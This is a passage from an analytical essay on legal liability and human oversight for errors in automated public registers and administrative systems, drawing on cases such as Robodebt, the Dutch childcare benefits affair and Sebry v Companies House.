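The agency had relied on an opinion from Bulgaria's data protection authority that the agency had no power to restrict data already published. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this non-binding opinion was not enough to free the agency from liability. The Court also repeated that a controller cannot escape liability merely by showing that an employee disobeyed its instructions. A registry in the position of Companies House could therefore not defend itself merely by showing that its staff had ignored a policy if the victim were an individual claiming under the GDPR.

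An award of €255 is small, but automated publication repeats the same mistake. If a registry published 10,000 founding documents this way and one shareholder in each won €255, it would owe €2.55 million. Software could also have helped prevent the problem, because identity numbers follow a fixed format and are easy to find before publication.

### Automated administration outside registers

Clerks in Poland's employment offices reportedly changed the category a profiling program had assigned to a job seeker in only about one case in 170 (0.6%). If the program had been wrong in 5% of cases, the clerks could have corrected at most 12% of its errors. Calculating the true share would require knowing how many categories were wrong. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government could not base the system on a ministerial regulation without proper rules in a statute, and the profiling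 ended in 2019.

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a useful human check. Social security staff used to investigate when a person's reported income differed from tax records, and they could ask employers for details. From 2015 the authorities largely left recipients to explain the difference. If recipients did not supply enough evidence, the system spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

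Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Averaging her income over the year made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system could issue a demand for repayment even though she had reported everything correctly. A caseworker who checked her payslips would have seen the problem.

The scheme lacked a caseworker, and officials also went ahead with it despite a 2014 warning from government lawyers that this use of averaging would need a change in the law. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and it later refunded about A$750 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

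People remained involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax authority used a machine-learning model to select applications for manual review, and foreign nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. The reviewing officials did not see why the model had selected an application. An official who is told only that an application is suspicious may well start looking for evidence of fraud.

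Because of the law and how it was interpreted, parents who had failed to pay or document a small part of the cost themselves often had to repay the whole benefit, which could ruin them financially. The courts accepted this until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and recognised victims became entitled to at least €30,000. The affair also contributed to the creation of the Dutch Algorithm Register.

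A registry could repeat parts of this. If a fraud model sent mostly foreign founders' applications for review, even a fair reviewer would find more defects among them, because nobody was reading the other files as closely.

### Correcting an entry and paying for the loss

Correcting a register is easy if nobody has relied on the error. If someone has, legal rules determine who gets the property and who gets money. The English case *Swift 1st v Chief Land Registrar* (2015) concerned a forged mortgage that HM Land Registry had registered. The lender, which had acted in good faith, accepted that the mortgage should come off the register, so the homeowner kept the property free of it. The Court of Appeal held that the registry had to indemnify the lender.

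An owner fares worse when a forger sells the house itself. Under Schedule 4 to England's Land Registration Act, an innocent buyer who is living there will usually keep it. The former owner can claim an indemnity, but if the register stays as it is, the compensation for the house cannot exceed its value at the time of the mistake. If the house was worth £300,000 then and £420,000 when the owner discovers the forgery, the owner can claim no more than £300,000 for it, possibly with interest, which may not be enough to buy a similar house.

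German law further limits the state's liability for its officials' fault. If the official was merely negligent, an owner who has lost a house must first try to recover the money from others, such as the forger or a careless notary. The state can make the official repay the compensation only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence, so a *Rechtspfleger* who makes an ordinary mistake does not risk financial ruin.

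Spanish registrars pay for losses caused by their mistakes first from their required security deposit and then from their other assets. A victim must claim within one year of learning of the loss, and generally within five years of the mistake. An heir who discovers a wrong entry eight years after it was made may therefore have no claim against the registrar, even if the registrar was clearly at fault.

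Several Australian states finance compensation funds from registration fees, which spreads the loss among everyone who uses the register. This suits software errors fairly well, since one bad rule can harm many owners and no individual official could afford to compensate them all. But a fund gives a registry little reason to fix the software unless someone investigates each payment and charges it to the registry's own budget.

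Professionals who prepare register entries may be liable for losses caused by their errors. *Superior Court finds firm liable for erroneous land transfer document* (Carolino, 2026) reports that a Canadian judge held a law firm liable for an incorrect transfer. The firm had either drafted the document wrongly or failed to review another lawyer's incorrect draft. A court could apply similar reasoning to a notary who submits a faulty draft written by AI, because the firm was liable even if someone else had written the draft.

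Courts sometimes give buyers a remedy other than suing for money. India's Supreme Court held that people who had bought flats in reliance on government permissions and official land revenue records should not suffer for the authorities' lapses (Mittal, 2026, *Can't Penalise Flat Buyers Who Relied On Official Documents*). It directed that the buyers receive an alternative site before any demolition.

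Victims of errors in company registers often have fewer rights. According to CMS's *Registrar of Companies owes duty of care to companies*, the duty of care recognised in *Sebry* covers only winding-up orders that the registrar records against the wrong company. Only that company can rely on it. A supplier that lost its best customer because of the false entry would have no claim on this basis, and neither would a company whose record showed a false director.

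### Whether the named person had control

In *Sebry*, the Registrar of Companies, who was also the chief executive of Companies House, was legally responsible for the register and agreed to pay any damages out of the registry's reserves. This put responsibility in roughly the right place. The clerk could control only how carefully he read the name. The Registrar had probably never seen the winding-up order, but could make sure that staff followed the policy, had enough time, and could correct data already sent to subscribers.

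Many proposals for human oversight would assign the role to someone whose position is much closer to the clerk's. That person could become a scapegoat, as the EDPS warns. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In Denmark, no employee in Hobro could have made up for staffing cuts that others had decided on before the system was ready.

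The best argument for having a named official is that someone can be asked to explain the decision and answer for it. The High Court learned why the 2003 policy had failed because the clerk could explain that he had mistaken it for training material. A computer log would have shown which record he changed and when, but not that he had misunderstood the policy. People who received Robodebt notices often struggled to reach anyone who could explain the calculation. A named official can also refuse to sign and tell a superior that the drafts are bad, which software won't do unless someone designs it to.

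This reply is convincing only if the official has the time and authority to refuse. Holding a registrar answerable is useful if they can stop the queue after finding three similar errors without missing a target. Otherwise, naming them mostly just puts a name on record. Finland also requires a named person to be responsible for the automated system itself, which helps because that person can change the rules and the staffing. A registry could name one person for the decision and another for the system, so that an inquiry could ask each about what they controlled.

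### What case reports leave out

None of these cases shows how often registries or their software make mistakes. At 200 documents a day, the clerk in *Sebry* would have handled about 44,000 in a year of 220 working days. No witness knew of an earlier case in which staff had identified the wrong company by name. His record was probably excellent, but people know about it only because of one error. The same may be true of a program that makes one well-known error among a million correct entries.

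Court cases also over-represent expensive errors and determined victims. A claim of about £9 million could justify a ten-day trial, but someone who loses €500 because of a wrong entry will usually give up or accept an apology. Small errors that affect thousands of people may therefore do more harm in total than is apparent from the judgments.

Successful checks leave even less evidence. When a registrar telephones an owner about an odd signature and the fraudster withdraws the application, there is no court judgment and often no statistic. The same is true when software blocks an order that lacks a company number. Registries could record these cases and who or what noticed the problem. The records would show whether people catch problems that the software misses, though they would not reveal errors that nobody noticed.
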